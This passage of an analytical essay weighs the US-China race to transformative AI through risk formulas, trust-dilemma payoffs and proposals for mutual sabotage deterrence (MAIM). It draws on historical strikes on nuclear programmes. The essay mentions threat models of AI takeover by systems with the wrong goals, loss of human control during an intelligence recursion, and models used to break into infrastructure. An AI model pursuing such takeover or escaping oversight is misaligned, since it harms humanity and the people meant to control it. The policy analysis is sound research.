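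That share could grow by the mid-2030s. Brandt and Segal surveyed foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations in spring 2026 (*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). Of those who answered, 54% expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to build leading models by 2035, while 46% expected only two or three. Few chose an answer in between. Respondents aged 65 or over were much more likely than younger ones to expect AI to spread widely. Reaching transformative AI first would also be much harder than building a leading model.

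The estimates are weakest for instability. A fragile state starting from scratch is unlikely to be first, but a contested succession, a coup or a takeover of the leading company could give someone careless control of a careful country's AI. There are no useful past cases to count, because nobody has yet had a transformative system to seize. If there were a 5% chance of this happening whenever the more careful country came first, it would add about three percentage points to the 41%. The 5% is invented, and a figure several times higher or lower would be just as easy to defend.

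### Which input matters most?

The total depends most on which country would be less careful. Moving *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 changes it by 18 percentage points. With *q* at 0.7, doubling *S* from 6 to 12 raises the total by only 6 points, from 35% to 41%, and cutting the lead from seven months to three raises it by another 5. To roughly match the effect of *q*, *p* would have to go from 1% to 43%, the lowest and highest values in the table of dates.

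The answer is different for someone who fears only that China will be first and less careful. The chance of that more than doubles, from 9% to 20%, when *S* goes from 6 to 12, but less than doubles, from 14% to 25%, when *q* goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The most important factor is therefore how much could still change the order of the states before transformative AI arrives, which makes it important how soon it arrives.

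## Does the risk justify hurrying to stay ahead?

A 10% to 25% chance that China will be first may look small. But if a Chinese victory would be much more dangerous than an American one, the United States has a reason to push that chance lower. The case for hurrying has four steps:

1. Someone will build transformative AI, whatever any one state decides.
2. A less careful or ill-meaning state may build it first.
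3. The more careful side should therefore keep a lead.
4. It should then spend that lead on safety, by slowing down when development becomes dangerous.

Without the fourth step, this would be an ordinary argument for national advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of the full argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its compute to alignment research. A state with a two-year lead could do either, but one with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all for safety". He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took the danger seriously would also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty.

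Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. Anthropic mainly fears automated repression, but it also argues that the first user of a powerful model gains a military advantage. It says the Chinese Communist Party could have used Mythos Preview to break into American infrastructure if a Chinese laboratory had built the model first. Anthropic also thinks that a close race would press companies to skip tests and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that safety talks with China would go better if the United States were far ahead.

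Anthropic proposes less of a rush than Aschenbrenner did. It mostly wants to hold China back through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. It rejects the word "race" because it expects a contest with no finish line. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, asks why the date for transformative AI has moved to 2028, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it in 2026 or 2027 as of January 2025. A delay of a year or so doesn't discredit the forecast, given how fast AI has advanced since. But a policy that makes sense only if the race is decided within two years needs more support than a forecast that has already slipped once.

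### What hurrying has to achieve

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is first, *r* the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *o* the chance of catastrophe if one's own side is first. Catastrophe here includes lasting domination as well as loss of control. The total risk is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*o*. These are the totals for some invented figures:

| Policy | *p* | *r* | *o* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
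| No change | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Hurrying, with a large loss of safety | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Hurrying, with a small loss of safety | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Slowing the rival, with no loss of safety | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Helping the rival take more care | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Taking more care oneself | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

Hurrying raises *r* as well as *o* because a rival that feels pressed will cut corners too. If hurrying lowers *p* by *d* and raises both *r* and *o* by *x*, the total risk changes by *x* − *d*(*r* − *o*), so hurrying reduces the risk only if *x* is less than *d*(*r* − *o*). In the example, that limit is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, so taking ten percentage points off the rival's chance of winning increases the total risk if it adds more than two points to both *r* and *o*.

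The condition doesn't contain *p*, so a higher chance of China winning doesn't strengthen the case for hurrying unless hurrying would also change that chance by more. How much hurrying can change the odds and how much worse a Chinese victory would be matter more than how close China is, which is what most arguments about the race concern.

The second of these is partly a question of values. An American who regards any Chinese victory as a catastrophe sets *r* at 1, and would accept up to eight extra points of danger to cut China's chance by ten. Someone who thinks the two countries are about equally dangerous would accept almost none. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position on the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (quoted by Katzke and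 Futerman in the paper discussed below).

The result also depends on whether the rival responds. If China responded to the less dangerous kind of hurrying by speeding up just as much, its chance of being first would return to 0.3. If its haste added another percentage point to the danger on each side, *r* would be 0.42, *o* would be 0.22, and the total would be 0.28. Hurrying looked worthwhile because it cut the total from 0.26 to 0.25, but after China's response both countries would be worse off than when they started.

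### Can a state spend its lead on safety?

The table gives some support to the fourth step of the argument. With these figures, each percentage point a state takes off its own risk lowers the total by 0.7 points, while each point it takes off the rival's chance of winning lowers it by only 0.2. A favourite therefore gains more from using its lead to reduce its own risk than from extending that lead. If it cut its own risk from 0.2 to 0.15, the total would fall even if the extra care let the rival's chance rise from 0.3 to 0.43.

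But Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up most or all of the United States' lead over China, which was four to eight months in the summer of 2026. His supporters can reply that this is why the United States needs a two-year lead. Armstrong's model partly supports them, since a leader with a larger gap can take more safety precautions.

The model assumes that the leader wants to use the gap in that way. The United States has led for years, yet its companies have weakened their pledges to pause, and President Trump cut the voluntary review of new models from 90 days to 30. A government with a two-year lead might decide that its security requires keeping all of it. None of Anthropic's three policy recommendations would commit anyone to slow down once the lead exists. Supporters could fix this by setting the terms in advance, for example with a law that requires longer tests as the measured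 lead grows.

Defenders of speed also say that slowing down early is a waste, because alignment researchers learn most from advanced systems and will eventually use them to do research. They would rather advance quickly and stop near the end. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Much safety research also consists of measuring how dangerous a system is, which helps little if the developer can't stop.

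They add that alignment addresses only one of the five dangers they list, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The others are misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of shocks that society can't absorb, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Governments would need laws, treaties and new institutions to deal with those, and faster models don't speed up parliamentary debate. AI might help negotiators find a compromise, as it has in some experiments on political discussion, but voters would still need time to decide whether to accept it.

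### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) think any argument for racing to superintelligence must assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They accept both assumptions and work out what else follows from them.

One implication is war. A state that expected to be at the winner's mercy would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to avoid this:

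- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no need to hurry.
- The leader might hide its project, but a rival could hardly miss the data centres and the electricity they used.
- The rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. A rival's spies can erase the lead by stealing the leader's work, but stopping them gives the rival a stronger reason to attack.

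Racing also makes loss of control more likely. Superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if the system's abilities grew too fast for rivals to respond, and such rapid growth would leave the least time to work out how to control it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in command of the system could use it to seize power at home, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from dictatorship might become a dictatorship.

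These arguments are strongest against someone who shares Aschenbrenner's belief in a sudden and complete victory. Someone who expects gradual gains, as Anthropic does when it denies there is a finish line, can reject the first assumption. But gradual gains also make hurrying less urgent, because the follower would have time to recover. The threat of war may also be weaker than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seems harmless, and they think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

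#### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Supporters of racing often see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. A state therefore prefers to hold back as long as its rival does.

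How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on the payoffs. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *t*, it can expect 10*t* from holding back and 2*t* + (1 − *t*) from racing. Holding back is better if *t* is above one in nine, so imperfect checks on the rival would be good enough. If the payoffs are closer together, with mutual restraint worth only 3 and racing alone worth 2.5, *t* must be above two thirds.

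Katzke and Futerman also show why a sensible state might race anyway. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it held back, there would be a 20% chance that China would build it, which the US government considers just as bad as losing control. It would then go ahead despite the 10% risk to humanity. An agreement that lowered the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision. But leaders don't always want what is best for their country. A ruler who expected to command the winning system might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and for him the race would be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

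*Against racing to AGI* begins with the prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs in two steps. Only their order is supposed to matter.

| One state's payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of racing added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

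In the last row, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so these payoffs don't show that racing is a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case also depends on the claims that cooperation would bring extra benefits, which would make mutual restraint better than racing alone, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. If each side copies the other, the choice is between mutual restraint, with a payoff of 3, and mutual racing, with a payoff of 1. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think this is never certain.

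Aschenbrenner would reply that China will join the race whatever Washington does. He expected the Chinese government to make an all-out effort once it saw AI companies' revenues and abilities soar, and thought it could succeed by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. More than two years later, both have soared, but there is still no public sign of a Chinese crash programme. That is evidence against his forecast, though the Communist Party's theory journal has published a warning about an intelligence explosion, which suggests that Beijing is paying attention.

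#### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, divide the dangers of a race into three: a rival might overtake the leader, a war might start, or humans might lose control of AI. Washington could easily overlook the first. If an American sprint persuaded China to mobilise its industry, the United States might put its own lead at risk.

Their argument about war holds even if nobody attacks a data centre. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but they can't measure an AI's capabilities that way, and tests of AI are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis over Taiwan, each believing that its AI gave it an advantage. One of them might not know that hackers had already disabled some of its systems. Even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to fire.

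Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a lead would produce the global safety rules Aschenbrenner wanted. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, then either frighten the Chinese government into accepting its rules or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner's precedent was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear power. But the Soviet Union and China already had the bomb when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and they kept it. The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together, is a better precedent for two rivals restraining everyone else than for one superpower restraining the other.

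They suggest giving away solutions to the alignment problem instead. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have hurt Americans too. In the table of policies, this means lowering *r*, which a state can do without going any faster. Sharing solutions could backfire if the rival intended to dominate others, or if safer technology tempted both sides to deploy sooner.

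### Would the first state stay on top?

The gap between *r* and *o* is largest for people who think the first state would rule the rest. Aschenbrenner compared that state's advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks while destroying an Iraqi army that lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributed the difference to military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expected such a lead to be enough to defeat even a nuclear power, for example by sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and mass-producing thousands of interceptors for every missile.

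Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state without AGI would be dangerous to invade because it could still destroy some of the attacker's cities. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If missile defence became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

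One can always imagine an AI that defeats each countermeasure. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, and tries to set some limits. No AI can break the laws of physics or predict a general who chooses his line of attack by tossing a coin in private. And no one can rehearse a disarming strike on a real enemy, though a huge number of things must go right at the first attempt. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

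Rendall and colleagues object that a danger isn't unlikely just because it is hard to imagine, and point out that before modern medicine nobody could have imagined viruses. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also says superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every enemy system, and repeats another report's comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. That conquest was less one-sided than the comparison suggests, since Hernán Cortés relied on tens of thousands of local allies and on smallpox. Still, Fearon shows only that disarming a nuclear power would be very hard, and he can't show that something far cleverer than people would fail to do it.

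LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and if it doesn't, AGI is a grave threat to international security whoever wins. In its view, both possibilities weaken the case for a race. People who fear China's intentions will answer that the threat could still be worse if China won. It could, but the argument for hurrying then depends on deterrence failing, which is the less likely case and the one in which war is most likely.

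CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes several ways AGI could shift power between states without a disarming strike. It could speed up economic growth, give one state more influence over what people around the world read and believe, or provide new military capabilities. But AGI would have to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives, and the state would have to put it to use, which would not always happen. CNAS also lists loss of control and political upheaval among the ways AGI could shift power, so the first state to build it could end up weaker.

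CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first. If that worked, coming second would not be a permanent defeat. It might not work against a rival with a long lead, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that such a lead is unlikely. Very advanced AI would probably overpower a country with only today's models, but that doesn't mean each new generation will overpower the one before it. A follower that steals or distils its rival's models may never be more than a generation or two behind.

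The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. In that time the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war. This counts against the idea that a decisive weapon is enough to make a state dominant. The parallel is imperfect because AI, unlike the bomb, may design better versions of itself.

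Codebreaking gives a better idea of what a lead of months could provide. Suppose a state's newest models found a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and its rivals' models could not yet find it. If the state kept quiet, it could perhaps read its rivals' messages for months. Such an advantage would be a good reason to care who is ahead.

But the rivals might soon find the same weakness, and the advantage would shrink as networks adopted newer standards. It would last longest against messages spies had already recorded. Reading those would help in a negotiation or a war but would not disarm a nuclear power.

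A lead of several months is therefore worth having, but it is unlikely to give the leader lasting control over a nuclear-armed rival. A rapid intelligence explosion could change that, though it would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI.

### An argument that every state can use

A Chinese strategist could make the same four-step argument for hurrying with the countries swapped. He could point out that American models have broken into real companies, that American laboratories have weakened their promises to pause, and that the American president speaks of "dominance". Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In Beijing, that hope sounds like a plan to end Communist Party rule.

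IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to be almost completely powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence. Being that powerless would mean that the Party had fallen or that China was no longer a great power. If both governments think their rival is twice as dangerous as they are, both will get the same answer from the risk formula and hurry, even though at most one of them can be right about who is more dangerous.

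This doesn't make the argument false. The physicists who feared a Nazi bomb judged the Nazi government correctly, even though they were wrong about its progress. But a government judging its rival's character does so in its own favour, using secret evidence, and some of its officials and companies benefit from a harsh verdict. It should expect to be wrong more often than it thinks. In the example, if the true gap between *r* and *o* is 0.05 rather than 0.2, the most danger that hurrying can add and still be justified falls from two percentage points to half a point.

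*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a stronger criticism, that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps to create one. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states failed to deal with threats to all humanity in the twentieth century. He found that they tended to treat such threats as matters of national security, which led them to rely on military force and deterrence. A government chooses how it describes a danger, and that choice affects how its rival reacts, even if, as Aschenbrenner could answer, silence would not have kept Beijing ignorant.

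The ethics of war offers a stricter standard. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a state may strike first only when its enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and when waiting would greatly increase the danger. Fear that the balance of power will shift in some future year does not meet this test. Hurrying isn't an attack, so it needs less justification. But it endangers people who have no say, including everyone outside the two countries, and a suspicion is weak grounds for exposing eight billion people to even a small chance of catastrophe.

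In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that some dangers justify very strong prevention. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a world in which nuclear powers could safely strike first and so would always be tempted to. He concludes that if there are black balls, humanity can reliably survive only with much better global governance and policing that can stop almost anyone from causing mass destruction. In the extreme case, everyone would wear a device that recorded them constantly.

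Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant. Other writers consider this objection decisive. The economist Robin Hanson, in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018), warns that a single government could ruin everyone with one bad decision, whereas separate states tend to fail one at a time. Émile Torres, in *Against Longtermism* (2021), objects that people who believe the whole future is at stake can justify almost anything, including preventive war.

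Even if Bostrom is right, his argument gives little support to a national race. He argues for institutions that can restrain every state, and a state that appoints itself to that role has strong reasons to excuse its own behaviour. Hurrying also speeds up invention, which could bring a catastrophic technology sooner. A government could use his argument to defend holding back a dangerous technology, but it would then have to accept the same limits at home.

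Washington and Beijing could make their reasons for hurrying less dangerous by basing them on things the other government can check and change. If American officials say they must stay ahead because Chinese companies don't test their models for dangerous abilities, those companies can start testing and show the results. But if the reason they give is the nature of the Communist Party, nothing Beijing does about AI will satisfy them, so it has no reason to try.

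## Could threats of sabotage or attack stop a rival from going first?

A government that can't persuade its rival to slow down could threaten to wreck the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers will do this. They thought a superpower would disable a rival's project before the rival could turn a lead in AI into lasting control over everyone else, and that if every state knew this, none would try to gain such control. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it.

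### The proposal

The threat escalates from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities beyond AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design their own successors with hardly any human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, in most projections, such a process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave other states time to act.

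They don't expect threats alone to keep the peace, and they set several conditions:

- Governments need a shared idea of what each step means, so that a small attack doesn't look like the start of a large one.
- They must tie their threats to specific dangers and keep discussing where the limits lie.
- They must let rivals see enough of their projects to know that nobody has crossed a limit.
- They must not fortify their data centres so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation.

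Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably.

Under the scheme, a careful American project that aimed at sole control of superintelligence would be as much a target as a reckless Chinese one. *Against racing to AGI* still prefers mutual deterrence to racing, because it would slow both states down. Sabotage of only one side, however, can change who finishes first. With an American lead of seven months and a standard deviation of 12 months, China's chance of being first was 28%. A six-month setback for the United States alone would raise that to 47%, and one for China alone would cut it to 14%.

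### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney looked for seven features of nuclear deterrence in the proposal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judged four of them missing and the other three doubtful. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response? | A nuclear attack | Progress beyond a limit that nobody has yet agreed |
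| Can a rival see the trigger? | Usually, within minutes | Only in part, through spying or disclosure |
| Would the response work? | Almost certainly | Perhaps, but less well against many scattered sites |
| Could the target rebuild? | Not for a very long time | Probably, within months or years |
| Who would believe the threat? | Most governments, since the victim would have little left to lose | Fewer, since the attacker would be starting a conflict |

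Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliation after an attack as nuclear deterrence does, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. It also doesn't require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage, since a government that expects sabotage from somewhere already has a reason to hold back.

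This answers the point about attribution but not the problem of credibility, because the state making the threat would have to strike first. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja argue from similar American warnings that a vague threat can still deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to draw a response. But everyone would notice an attack on a power grid, whereas AI research becomes more automated a little at a time.

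### Could anyone tell when to act?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, tested the proposal against the general theory of deterrence. The paper lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing a line, others must be able to monitor that line, and everyone must know where it is. The state making the threat must have both the means and the will to carry it out. The target must care about harms and benefits, and the threatened harm must outweigh what it would gain by crossing the line.

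According to Abecassis, the worst problems are with the line that would trigger an attack. Training a model for ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research, and users can find new abilities in it after training. A state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Some of those steps have already happened, since coding agents do a large share of AI engineering. Waiting for full automation before attacking leaves the least time to react, and Abecassis thinks the remaining progress might then happen too fast for anyone to respond.

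He also finds the argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals open their projects to inspection, but without inspection a state can't see what it is threatening to punish, so the threat isn't credible.

Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and adds that sudden jumps in ability could surprise states. Even good spies would raise many false alarms about a rare event. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion. If spies detect 80% of real cases but also raise the alarm in 10% of cases where no recursion has begun, only about 30% of their alarms would be genuine.

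Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND concluded that the proposal would make war more likely. Each side would watch the other obsessively and might attack by mistake, in what they called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before its rival struck. That would speed up the last stage of the race, when a careful developer would most want time for tests.

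Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that their measures would reduce both dangers. They are right that a state could panic and attack without any doctrine. But a government that had publicly promised to act would find it harder to ignore a warning it doubted.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

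Mazarr replies that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to rebuild or move their work to other sites. A developer can also restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects slowed down, but spying, cyberattacks and even missile strikes never halted them.

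A threat that only makes success less likely may not deter anyone. Suppose a state values sole control of superintelligence at 100, and the attempt costs it 10. If sabotage works with probability *s*, the attempt is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10, so the state should go ahead unless *s* is above 90%. Rehman and his co-authors made the same point, arguing that a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme, which is all it would lose in a successful attack.

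The threat is stronger if it includes a further punishment. If the state also lost 40 when it failed, through attacks on things other than AI, it should give up once *s* is above about 64%. Abecassis expects the proposal to drift towards such threats, which are much more likely to start a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the proposal could be useful even against a state that carried on. Limited sabotage would show how seriously others took the danger and might push the state towards safer methods. The state would also have to spend money on defence, and if it still refused to talk, others would know its intentions. These benefits are plausible, but they would come from slowing and exposing a project rather than stopping it.

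In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal counted stealing a model's weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. If the concern is that a less careful state will be first, theft is the worst kind of sabotage, because it leaves the careful state's project intact but gives the less careful state the same model.

### Why a weakening state might attack

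James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, explained the logic of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so he asked why they don't avoid it by agreeing on a division that reflects their strength. One answer is the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise to be generous later, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is stronger.

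Suppose two states divide something worth 100 this year and again next year. If they fight now, the winner takes everything in both years, and each side loses 10 in the war. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10, or 130. The rising state can expect 50.

Next year the rising state will have superintelligence, and the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 10%. A war then would gain the declining state 10 on average and cost it 10, so the rising state could avoid war without offering it anything. The most the declining state can get from peace is therefore 100, which is everything this year and nothing next year, and it would get more by attacking now.

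Both states would gain from a 70–30 split in each year, which would give the declining state 140 instead of 130 and the rising state 60 instead of 50. The deal fails because the rising state would have no reason to honour it in the second year.

Two changes to the example make peace possible. If the declining state would still have at least a 40% chance of winning next year, the rising state could give it enough this year to prevent a war. This first change fits Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no government will face a moment when it must attack or submit. If the war did more than 40 worth of damage to each side, fighting would be worse than losing everything in the second year. Nuclear weapons increase that damage.

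### What earlier attacks achieved

Governments have considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme before. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's bomb project, or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that an attack could only delay the bomb. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

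China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had not expected a test before the end of the year, and they had thought the bomb would use plutonium. It used uranium from a plant that they thought was not yet producing any, so a strike on the suspected plutonium plant would have missed the material for the first bomb. The disaster some officials had feared did not follow, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

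In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built near Baghdad, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Its method was slower and more difficult, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

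Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 was more successful. Syria did not retaliate and never rebuilt the reactor. Iraq and Syria each depended on foreign help for a single large plant. The United States and China have many data centres and can build more, though American companies rely on Taiwan for their best chips. Export controls, a milder form of prevention, exploit a similar dependence.

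Covert sabotage has a weaker record. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. MIRI estimates that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Iran replaced the damaged ones, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also names Allied sabotage against Germany's wartime nuclear project and American cyber sabotage against North Korea's as precedents. But the German army had already lost interest in a bomb, and North Korea built one despite the sabotage.

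In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The Pentagon estimated that this set the programme back by up to two years. Just before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors then lost access to the sites and could not say what had happened to the material. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's continuing effort to stop Iran's programme. The comparison suggests that attackers may have to strike repeatedly, and the United States and Israel did attack again at the end of February 2026. The second war had wider aims, including Iran's missiles and its government, so it is a poor test of what strikes can do to a nuclear programme.

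### Data centres as targets

Iran attacked large commercial data centres during the 2026 war. In March, it hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, and customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, as TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports.

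Russia had done something similar on a smaller scale. According to Microsoft, an early Russian missile attack in 2022 targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. Ukraine had changed its law just before the invasion so it could move government data to servers abroad, and its ministries kept working.

These attacks support both sides of the argument about MAIM. A drone can put a data centre out of use for more than six months, which is close to the American lead over China. But the affected users moved elsewhere. A large training run would be harder to move than a government database or an online shop, because it needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and few other sites have that many to spare.

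The attacks may also encourage states to protect their data centres. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering underground ones. If owners can keep these cool enough to run the largest AI systems, sabotage would become harder. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if missile strikes were the only threat left.

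### Why two nuclear powers are different

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them, and neither did China in 1964. Iran was already fighting the United States when it hit Amazon's data centres, which were in two countries without nuclear weapons. A closer precedent is from 1969, when the Soviet Union and China were fighting on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had a small number of bombs by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

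China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads and the United States has thousands, so an attack by either country on the other's data centres would put the attacker's own cities at risk. Neither could be sure that the other would see such a strike as limited, particularly if the target also served the military.

That should make leaders cautious, but it doesn't rule out an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Rendall and colleagues also worry that an AI race could help turn a crisis over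 Taiwan into a war.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that would push leaders towards a preventive attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, concludes that the probability of war is low, and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

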